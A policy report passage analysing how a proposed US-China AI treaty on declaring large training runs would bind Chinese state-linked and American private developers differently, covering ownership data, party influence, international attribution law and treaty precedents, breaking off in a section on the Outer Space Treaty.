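# Unequal effects of AI treaties on state-linked Chinese and private American developers

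## What an AI treaty would ask of Washington and Beijing

Treaties bind states under international law, so a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would bind the governments of the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field. But companies build most frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In this report, a developer is a company or institute that trains frontier models.

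Mostly people outside government would have to comply with an AI treaty, so a government that signs one has to implement it through laws, agencies and orders that reach domestic firms. Washington has done this in other industries. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for companies. After the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals concerned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases as precedents for restricting AI companies.

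The same treaty provision could require quite different work from Washington and Beijing because they influence developers in different ways. A developer is state-linked if a government has influence over it through shares, votes, party bodies, licences, funding or informal direction, whether or not the government owns it. Such links are common in China. American developers are private companies that Washington influences mainly through statutes, contracts and the courts.

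### One duty, from treaty text to data centre

A single sample duty makes the two systems easier to compare. The one used here comes from Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article on what nuclear arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines a US-China agreement whose central rule is that each country must declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and that no run of that size may go ahead without declaration and monitoring.

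Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers as specialised chips process data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It is a workable measure because a very large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But it is only a proxy for capability, because some gains now come from letting a finished model calculate for longer when it answers, which involves no new training run to declare. Daley accepts that negotiators would have to revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

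Under the sample duty, a developer could train as large a model as it could afford, provided the rival government knew about the run beforehand. Daley chose a warning over a cap because two competitors might accept it while they go on competing. He assumes that both countries have an interest in such warnings, but does not try to prove it. If a big enough lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to give any warning.

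Suppose a developer plans a run above the threshold in a rented data centre. Before the other country can rely on the warning, six things have to be in place:

1. **Treaty text.** The two governments settle the threshold, the chips that count, how early a declaration must come and what amounts to a serious breach.
2. **Domestic law.** Each country makes the declaration compulsory for its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters.
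3. **Agency.** An office receives the declarations, with the power to demand more information and to penalise a firm that keeps quiet.
4. **Developer or data centre.** The developer files its plan, and the data centre keeps records of chip use that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
5. **Evidence.** A technical secretariat, which the two governments run jointly, receives a narrow set of those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
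6. **Foreign check.** If the figures do not fit, the secretariat asks for managed access: inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

Daley describes most of this chain in his article. He says little about the agency, but he expects export-control authorities and intelligence services to do much of the work alongside laboratories, cloud firms and chip makers, each with its own secrets and incentives.

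The treaty text and the foreign checks would be the same for both countries, but the domestic law, the agency and the government's control over the developer would differ. Most of the disagreement about unequal treaties is about those differences. Failures in these domestic parts matter even if the government signed sincerely. If the legislature never passes the law, or the agency cannot see into a private data centre, the other side gets no warning. A warning after training has finished is not much better, because the developer can already copy and use the model. Whether one firm's silence would put its country in breach depends on the international law of attribution. Daley is concerned about the checks, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival can also reveal secrets.

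### How far a treaty could go

The sample duty is mild compared with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They expect that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their agreement would stop work towards it, possibly for decades. It has fifteen articles and sets up an executive council with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto.

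The draft sets its limits in numbers. Scher and colleagues call them best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

| What the draft counts | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in any training run | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Calculations in further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Calculations in any run below those bans | Above 10²² | Report, approval and monitoring |
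| Chips in one cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. The cluster would take around a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴. The limit on chips therefore reinforces the limit on training, because anyone cheating with only a small unregistered cluster would reach 10²⁴ very slowly.

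The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computation developers had already used to train models when the draft came out. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI estimated that, as of 2025, roughly thirty models had been trained with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, but no developer could train a larger successor in the usual way.

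The government would have to report any permitted training run above 10²² before it began and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train even a fairly small model, and a Chinese company would need an American's. The technical body could also order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

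Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each country would have to find every AI chip cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and hand over a register giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even between domestic sites, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

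Limits on hardware would not hold for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose systems or cut their computing needs, techniques for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would review some of this work, and the rest would be prohibited. Each government would have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make enforcement more practical. But governments would then be policing the work of individual scientists as well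 as companies.

Each party promises to stay within the training limits itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. The same wording covers a state laboratory and a venture-backed start-up. The draft largely leaves each government to find its own legal means of complying.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages. At first, the two countries would voluntarily tell each other about major training runs before starting them, a looser form of the sample duty. Binding limits would come later. The sample duty therefore falls between the present situation and the full draft.

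### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official talks on AI between the United States and China stalled at a meeting in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude from that meeting that delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping took up the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China then announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

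In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks that China's commerce ministry described as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump's public statements were different. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he wrote on the morning of his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was.

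Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the only written result so far. The two sides set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers this in three sentences. The White House wording, printed beside the Chinese text in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that the administration prefers the term "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

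On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the session was still pending, and neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

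Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but gave no specifics, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

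The statement about military decisions came from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

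None of this places a binding duty on a developer in either country. The military understanding, if it holds, concerns what armed forces do with AI, and the dialogue commits officials to meet. The incident channel comes closest to affecting companies, since an incident may well begin inside one of their systems. But the September text does not require firms to report incidents to their governments, and it contains no compute threshold or penalty. Some analysts would go little further. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and they advise against anything resembling an arms-control deal.

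### Equal duties and equal burdens

A treaty can impose equal duties, with the same wording for all parties, but unequal burdens, because some parties need more effort to comply. For example, two imaginary countries might both promise to declare every large training run thirty days ahead. The first has three developers and a licensing office that already sees their plans. The second has far more to do, because it has ten developers and no office with the right to ask for their plans. Its legislature must first pass a law, which the companies can then challenge in court.

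Legal work is only one kind of burden. If the first country runs secret military projects in the data centres that foreign inspectors visit, an inspection could hurt it more than the second. The country ahead in the technology also gives up more under a cap. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft, although its limits are the same for both sides. So the burdens need not all fall on one country, and they are hard to add up.

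Whether China matches the first country and the United States the second depends on how each system works in practice. The questions are what the same treaty duty would demand of each country, whether equal duties would in practice burden one side more and which side that would be, and whether carrying them out would push the United States toward tighter state control of AI. No binding US-China AI treaty exists, so the answers are inferences from company records, domestic law, earlier treaties and what the two governments had done by December 2026.

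## How closely Chinese AI developers are tied to the state

Ownership records give little support to the premise, behind many arguments about an AI treaty, that Chinese developers are arms of the state. Founders control several of the leading start-ups, and much of their outside money comes from private technology companies. But state investors have bought in quickly during 2026, and the Communist Party can pressure a company without owning any of it. The premise matters because, if it were true, Beijing could carry out the sample duty with a single instruction, and a hidden training run at a Chinese laboratory would almost certainly be the government's own doing.

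A developer can be tied to the state in five ways, any of which can exist without the others. Economic ownership is a claim on the company's value and profits. Voting power is the ability to choose who runs the company or to block its decisions. Party organisation means a Communist Party branch or committee inside the company. Dependence on state funding and computing means the company would struggle without money or chips from public bodies. Exposure to official direction is the likelihood that managers will do what officials ask, whether or not the law requires it.

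### What the shareholder records show

The most detailed public figures on ownership come from *Built and Owned* (2026) by WireScreen, a firm that traces the ownership of Chinese companies. The study follows the shareholders of five developers that began as start-ups back to their ultimate owners, using records as of 6 August 2026. It reports look-through percentages, which multiply the stakes along each chain of ownership. For example, if a fund owns 10% of a developer and a city government put up 30% of the fund's money, the city's look-through share of the developer is 3%.

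That 3% is an economic interest. The fund's manager would normally cast the votes for the whole 10%, possibly without consulting the city. WireScreen warns that voting rights, board seats and nominee arrangements can each separate ownership from control.

| Developer | Who controls it | State capital in WireScreen's records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with an 81.6% look-through interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
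| Moonshot AI | Founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, across eighteen government bodies |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% at Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, with 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure |
| StepFun | Unclear until the company files a new register | State investors from Shanghai, percentage unknown |

Liang built DeepSeek with money from his own hedge fund and took no outside investment until June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself. Investors had to pay into a limited partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting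 units and agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund holds 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote. Beijing may have wanted that vote for status or information, but a holder of 0.28% cannot outvote Liang, and WireScreen reports no veto attached to the stake.

DeepSeek raised far more after WireScreen took its snapshot. In October it raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). State capital made up about 27% of the money, against 2% in the June round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by the American technology outlet The Information. The state's 27% of the round comes to about 28 billion yuan, which at the reported valuation would buy only 4% or 5% of DeepSeek. The same calculation for the June round gives the state a stake of about a quarter of one per cent, close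 to what WireScreen found.

Registration records from November list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in the partnership set up for DeepSeek's October round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek had not disclosed the terms by then, so it is unclear whether any of the new state money comes with voting rights.

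Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold a combined 18.1% indirectly, through funds and partnerships. The largest holders are the national pension fund (7.4%), Shenzhen's finance bureau (2.7%), the central government's asset commission (1.3%) and the city of Yangzhou (1%). The smallest are district offices with about 0.1% each. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5%), guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) separately, so total state money in the company may exceed 18.1%. But Yang alone has a majority, and a pension fund and a dozen or more local offices, most of them investing through private fund managers, are not an obvious means of directing a laboratory.

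The mix varies widely among the other three companies. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and names its state shareholders in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing. MiniMax listed there a day later. Yan's investment vehicles held only 22.7% of MiniMax's shares after it sold new shares in July, but shares with extra votes keep him in charge. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. State investment vehicles from Shanghai and the insurer China Life joined a funding round for StepFun in January 2026. StepFun changed its legal form in April, and WireScreen was still waiting for the new register.

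Most of these percentages cover only the Chinese operating company. Several of the developers expanded under a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Venture investors hold their shares in that parent, which files nothing in China. The state's 18.1% stake in Moonshot's Beijing company may therefore not amount to 18.1% of the whole group. MiniMax is the exception, because its parent is listed and has to publish its shareholders.

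### The state as investor, regulator and customer

Legal scholars Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim also found little state equity in an older set of companies, fifteen firms that the science ministry had named as national champions in AI between 2017 and 2019 (*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, 2025). The average state holding was 6.17% in December 2024. That average matches their table, which lists five firms with state equity, although their text counts three. The other ten, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, had none at the level they examined.

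They argue that the Chinese state guides such companies through three roles. As an investor, it can gain a say in a company's decisions with a small stake. When a subsidiary of China Mobile bought into the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the agreement created a strategy committee that includes at least one director nominated by China Mobile. A "golden share", often a stake of just 1%, goes further by giving the state special rights, such as a veto over investments or senior appointments. A fund under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, and Cheng and Lim say such deals often bring access to the board.

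The state often regulates through local governments, which compete to attract AI companies with subsidies and sometimes with lenient enforcement. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 under a local pilot scheme, two years before the national aviation authority approved its service. Companies also influence the state. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, submitted more than fifty proposals as a member of the national legislature. A city that has competed to attract a developer might be slow to report it for an undeclared training run, even if Beijing wanted to comply with the treaty.

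The state is also a large customer. Cheng and Lim read government contracts and found strict limits on what firms can do with the data, although some scholars have assumed that contractors can use surveillance data freely. The facial-recognition firm Yitu had to give a railway police bureau its source code and delete the data it handled. Huawei had to return or destroy all the data it processed for Sichuan province's government cloud, or pay 30% of the contract's value.

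Cheng and Lim conclude that companies' relationship with the state is collaborative and negotiated rather than simply one of command. Their evidence on formal arrangements is good, but it comes from public documents and a few interviews, and they accept that informal deals may exist. Their sample is also old for this purpose. It includes an insurer and a tutoring company but none of the five start-ups that WireScreen traced.

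### Money and computing

Chinese technology companies have difficulty avoiding state money. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital commitments that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. One reason is that foreign investors pulled back. Their share of the value of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

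Investors at each stage attach their own conditions to this money. Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, describes a chain in which a national fund finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds usually run by private managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so they often require a company to bring investment back to their area. Private managers want a quick exit. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and in about two-thirds of those cases the founder is personally liable. These founders have good reason to keep investors happy, but the investors may want a new local office or a stock-market listing.

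National funds can have clearer strategic aims. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek so that the company's models would fit with the rest of China's AI industry. If DeepSeek's widely used models run well on domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend, more developers will buy those chips. On this view, the state is buying influence over particular product decisions, which is much less than day-to-day control.

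The best-funded developers can still choose their backers to some extent. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups in WireScreen's study, and DeepSeek needed almost no state money in June. Their need for computing power may tie them more closely to the state. In May 2026, Moonshot added China Mobile and state funds from Beijing and Shanghai to its shareholders (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). In the same article, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that state investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital, and that China Mobile could give Moonshot a more secure supply of computing. DeepSeek is reportedly building its own large data centre in Inner Mongolia (Global Times, 2026, *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*). That would make it less dependent on other companies' clouds, though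 it would still need land and electricity from public bodies.

### Control without ownership

If Chinese officials could direct companies without owning them, shareholder records would not show how much control the state has. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) made the classic version of this argument in *Beyond Ownership*, claiming that the Chinese state has more control over private firms, and less over state-owned firms, than its shareholdings suggest.

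Researchers looked up the founders or controllers of China's hundred largest private companies and found that ninety-five were current or former members of party-state bodies such as people's congresses. So were the founders of eight of the ten largest internet firms. The researchers also found that private companies received large subsidies and that industry associations, staffed by former officials, could supervise whole industries. One such association had to approve the export prices of every vitamin C producer.

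However, a seat in a people's congress is weak evidence of obedience. Milhaupt and Zheng say these bodies' powers are largely symbolic and suggest that entrepreneurs join to show loyalty, gain useful contacts and keep greedy local officials away. Their central idea is capture, in which successful firms of every kind grow close to officials and influence policy in their own favour.

Later events are better evidence of what the state can do to a private company. During the 2021 crackdown on technology firms, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan. They also had the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps removed from app stores and forced it to give up its New York listing, as Wang describes. The government did not need a controlling stake in either company to do this. Any developer that saw this would think hard before defying a clear order from the top leadership.

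The party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any enterprise with three or more full party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In private firms, the branch's official tasks include promoting party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law, but it has no general right to appoint managers. In the largest state-owned groups, the party's personnel department chooses the top executives. A branch in a private laboratory may still give officials information, but its influence is hard to measure from outside. A February 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI, which WireScreen reuses, marks seven as party members, only one of whom is a chief executive.

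Foreign governments worry most about the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which was passed after Milhaupt and Zheng's article. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Another article requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations, but a company that objected would have little chance of a public, independent hearing. The law covers only intelligence work and does not give officials a general right to manage companies. But it poses a more troubling problem for a treaty, because a developer that trained a model for the intelligence services could not lawfully tell a foreign inspector about it.

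Milhaupt and Zheng also claim that the state has weak control over the firms it owns, a point that often gets less attention. In March 2010 the central government's asset commission ordered 78 state-owned groups to leave the property business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded. The commission owned these groups outright, but even an owner's order can fail when obeying it would cost the firm a lot of money and officials do not follow up.

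Both accounts can be right about different decisions. Cheng and Lim describe routine business, where companies bargain with officials and often get their way. Milhaupt and Zheng's argument is stronger when the leadership decides an issue is political. A treaty with the United States on advanced AI would certainly be political, at least while the leadership cared about keeping it.

### The large platforms and the state laboratories

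Besides the start-ups, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei train their own models, and Alibaba and Tencent also finance start-ups that compete with them. None of the four is state-owned in the ordinary sense. Huawei's employees hold its shares under a scheme that gives the founder a veto, but lending by a state bank helped it to grow. In 1998 the headquarters of China Construction Bank gave it 3.9 billion yuan in buyer's credit, or 45% of all such credit the bank extended that year. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. These companies have more money and computing power of their own than start-ups do, but they also have more to lose, because officials can threaten their payment, gaming or video businesses.

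Some Chinese AI laboratories are closely tied to the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit under state control, and the government funds Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and backs the Shanghai AI Lab. Beijing could make such institutes comply with a treaty by controlling their budgets and appointing their directors. But WireScreen treats private start-ups as the leading companies, so a treaty that China applied only to its state institutes would leave out much of the country's most advanced AI development.

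### The same tests for an American developer

By comparison, the US government has no known stake in OpenAI, though the Trump administration reportedly discussed buying one in 2026, as Zhang notes. A non-profit foundation has appointed the company's board since a restructuring in October 2025, so the government has no vote on its members. No political party has a branch with a legal role inside the company. OpenAI gets most of its money and computing from private companies, but it also has defence contracts, and its finance chief once suggested that a federal "backstop" could help pay for its infrastructure. Officials can put pressure on OpenAI, but it can refuse, complain to the press and sue, with a real chance of winning. A company such as Moonshot differs fundamentally from OpenAI because it has a party presence and no independent court to appeal to, although their money and government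 contracts differ only in degree.

### Which ties would matter for keeping a treaty

To keep the sample duty, a government has to know about a large training run and be able to make the developer declare it. Economic ownership helps with neither. Beijing would not learn when a run was starting through Yangzhou's 1% stake in Moonshot. State shareholdings could make enforcement harder, because a government loses money when it fines or halts a company it partly owns. Zhang raises this conflict of interest about American proposals, and it applies equally to the state investors in DeepSeek.

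A state shareholder's vote matters if it comes with a board seat or a veto, since a director can ask about spending on computing and a veto could stop a training run. Golden shares may give the state a board seat or a veto at some large platforms. There is no sign in the records of either at Moonshot, where the state invests through fund managers.

Computing is probably the developers' most useful tie to the state for detecting a training run. If a developer trains in a data centre that China Mobile or another state company operates, the operator can see that the chips are in use, and officials can ask it for the records. A party branch in the firm might also pass on what employees know. These ties would make it harder for a firm to break a treaty without the central government knowing, although a developer with its own data centre and a friendly city government would have more opportunity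 to try.

Exposure to official direction matters most for making a developer comply, and here China probably has the advantage the premise describes. A founder with 81.6% of the shares could quickly agree to a declaration, and would find it very hard to refuse one that the top leadership wanted. But the leadership could also use its influence to order a developer to hide a training run. The developer would have little means of resisting that order, and its staff would take a serious risk by reporting it abroad.

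## When a company's conduct counts as its country's breach

If a Chinese laboratory hid a large training run, the United States would want to hold China responsible, and China could answer that a private company had acted alone. The company would not have broken the treaty, because only the two governments made promises in it. Whether China had broken it would depend partly on the law of attribution, which determines when a person's or firm's act counts as the state's, and partly on a few words in the treaty.

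### When a private act becomes an act of the state

The standard statement of the law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify international law. Courts and governments generally accept its articles as customary law, which binds every state, though the articles are not a treaty. A state is in breach when conduct attributable to it violates one of its obligations, and failing to act can count as conduct.

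Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed forces, courts and local governments. Their official acts are acts of the state even when officials exceed their orders. If city officials in Shenzhen helped a laboratory conceal a training run from Beijing, China would still be responsible for what they did. The United States would likewise be responsible if a Texas state agency helped a laboratory conceal a run from Washington.

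Article 5 covers bodies outside the government to which the law gives some governmental authority. The International Law Commission's examples are private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A company's conduct counts under this article only while the company is using that authority. Training a model is normally a commercial activity, so few developers would fall under Article 5, even if they had large government contracts.

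Article 8, which matters most for developers, attributes private conduct to a state if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A minister's phone call could be enough if someone could prove it, but general influence would not. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court did not attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct in arming and training the rebels.

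By that standard, an accuser would need evidence linking Chinese officials to the particular training run. The Chinese leadership's ability to punish a disobedient founder does not make everything the founder does an act of China.

State ownership also does not settle whether a company's conduct counts as the state's. Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, notes that one United Nations definition counts a company as state-owned even if the government has only a significant minority stake. But the International Law Commission treats even a wholly state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises governmental powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. In one of its examples, a claim over property seized by Iran's national oil company, the seizure was not attributed to Iran because nobody could show that Iran had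 used its ownership to direct it. A developer could therefore act independently despite being state-owned, or act on state orders without having any state shareholders.

### What a government owes when a firm acts alone

A state can still be in breach over a private act if it had a duty to prevent or stop that act. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps but not to guarantee success. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice found that the seizure was not at first an act of Iran. Iran was in breach anyway, because diplomatic law required it to protect the embassy and its authorities had done nothing to do so. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

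Iran had a specific duty to protect diplomats. The nearest general rule for AI requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, but a training run may well finish without harming anyone. A duty to prevent undeclared runs would therefore probably have to come from the treaty itself.

The steps a government can reasonably be expected to take depend on what it is able to do. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state's capacity to influence the perpetrators affects how much it must do to stop them. If that reasoning carried over to AI, Beijing would have to do more to prevent breaches because of its informal power over its developers. It would be hard for a government to justify letting a prohibited training run continue if it could have halted the run with one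 instruction.

### One hidden run under three wordings

Suppose that a national fund owns 0.3% of a Chinese developer and that no government owns any part of an American one. Each company trains a model above the agreed threshold without declaring it. The table shows when each company's government would be in breach under three possible versions of the duty, and the results are the same for both countries.

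| Treaty wording | Government ordered the run | Government knew and helped | Government did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parties shall not" | Breach | Probably no breach, unless it also controlled the run | No breach |
| "The parties shall not conduct or knowingly support" | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| "The parties shall ensure that no one under their jurisdiction" | Breach | Breach | Breach if it had not taken reasonable steps |

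A treaty rule that begins "The parties shall not" covers only conduct attributable to a government. If both companies acted alone, neither country is in breach, and the fund's 0.3% stake doesn't change that. Since companies do most frontier training in both countries, this wording would leave most of it outside the treaty.

The same wording could still affect the two countries unequally, because an American order would be easier to discover. It would probably be recorded in a contract, and American employees could report it more safely than Chinese employees could report a Chinese order. The United States would therefore find it harder to prove a breach by China than China would to prove one by the United States.

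Adding "or knowingly support" makes the rule cover money, chips and other help. The national fund's investment is support for the Chinese developer, but the United States would also have to show that officials knew about the hidden run. China would face the same problem of proof if an American developer had a defence contract or a data centre on federal land. Governments have more opportunities to commit this kind of breach through state-linked firms, because officials are closer to those firms' money and computing. The wording also gives both governments a reason not to ask what developers are running, since an agency that never learns of a run cannot knowingly support it.

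### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried this wording, in a political commitment rather than a treaty. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage, and neither government promised to stop private hackers it did not know about.

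In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the China-based groups it followed had gone from about sixty successful intrusions a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of Chinese hacking. Another security company, CrowdStrike, had reported attempted intrusions into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge.

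Later cases showed how hard it was to prove who was responsible. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a Guangzhou security firm, with hacking Siemens and two other companies. Outside researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two employees of a Tianjin company with a long hacking campaign against technology firms, and this time alleged that the men had worked in association with the ministry's local bureau. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation.

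American investigators had taken three years to make that case publicly, and China could still dispute it because it depended on what officials had known and done. A hidden training run would be over long before a similar investigation could finish.

### What "ensure" adds

If a treaty said that "the parties shall ensure that no one under their jurisdiction" carries out a prohibited training run, an accuser would not need to show that officials had ordered the run or known about it. Breach would depend on what the government had done to prevent it. The MIRI draft contains a promise of this kind about entities within a party's jurisdiction.

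Courts have read a duty to "ensure" as less strict than a guarantee. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the duty of states to ensure that the deep-sea mining companies they sponsor follow the rules. It held that a sponsoring state must do its utmost, including by passing and enforcing suitable laws, but is not automatically responsible when a company breaks the rules despite those efforts.

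Under that standard, whether either hidden run put a country in breach would depend on how that country supervised its developer. Suppose American law required declarations and an agency checked them, but the developer falsified its records. The United States would probably not be in breach, provided it acted once it found out. If it had no such law, it probably would be. China could not defend itself by citing an unenforced regulation or the state's small stake in the developer.

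Negotiators who wanted more certainty could make each government responsible for every run in its territory as if the run were its own. Space law already has a similar rule.

### How private companies got into the Outer Space Treaty

The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space. In 1962 it proposed a declaration under which all space activities would be carried out "solely and exclusively by States" (Dula, *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty*). The Soviet jurist G. P. Zhukov later defended this position by saying that private industry, if free to act in space, would engage in a kind of piracy. Soviet lawyers also argued that states were ultimately responsible under international law, and were therefore the proper actors in a region that no state owned (*The Outer Space Treaty at 50*, The Space Review, 2017).

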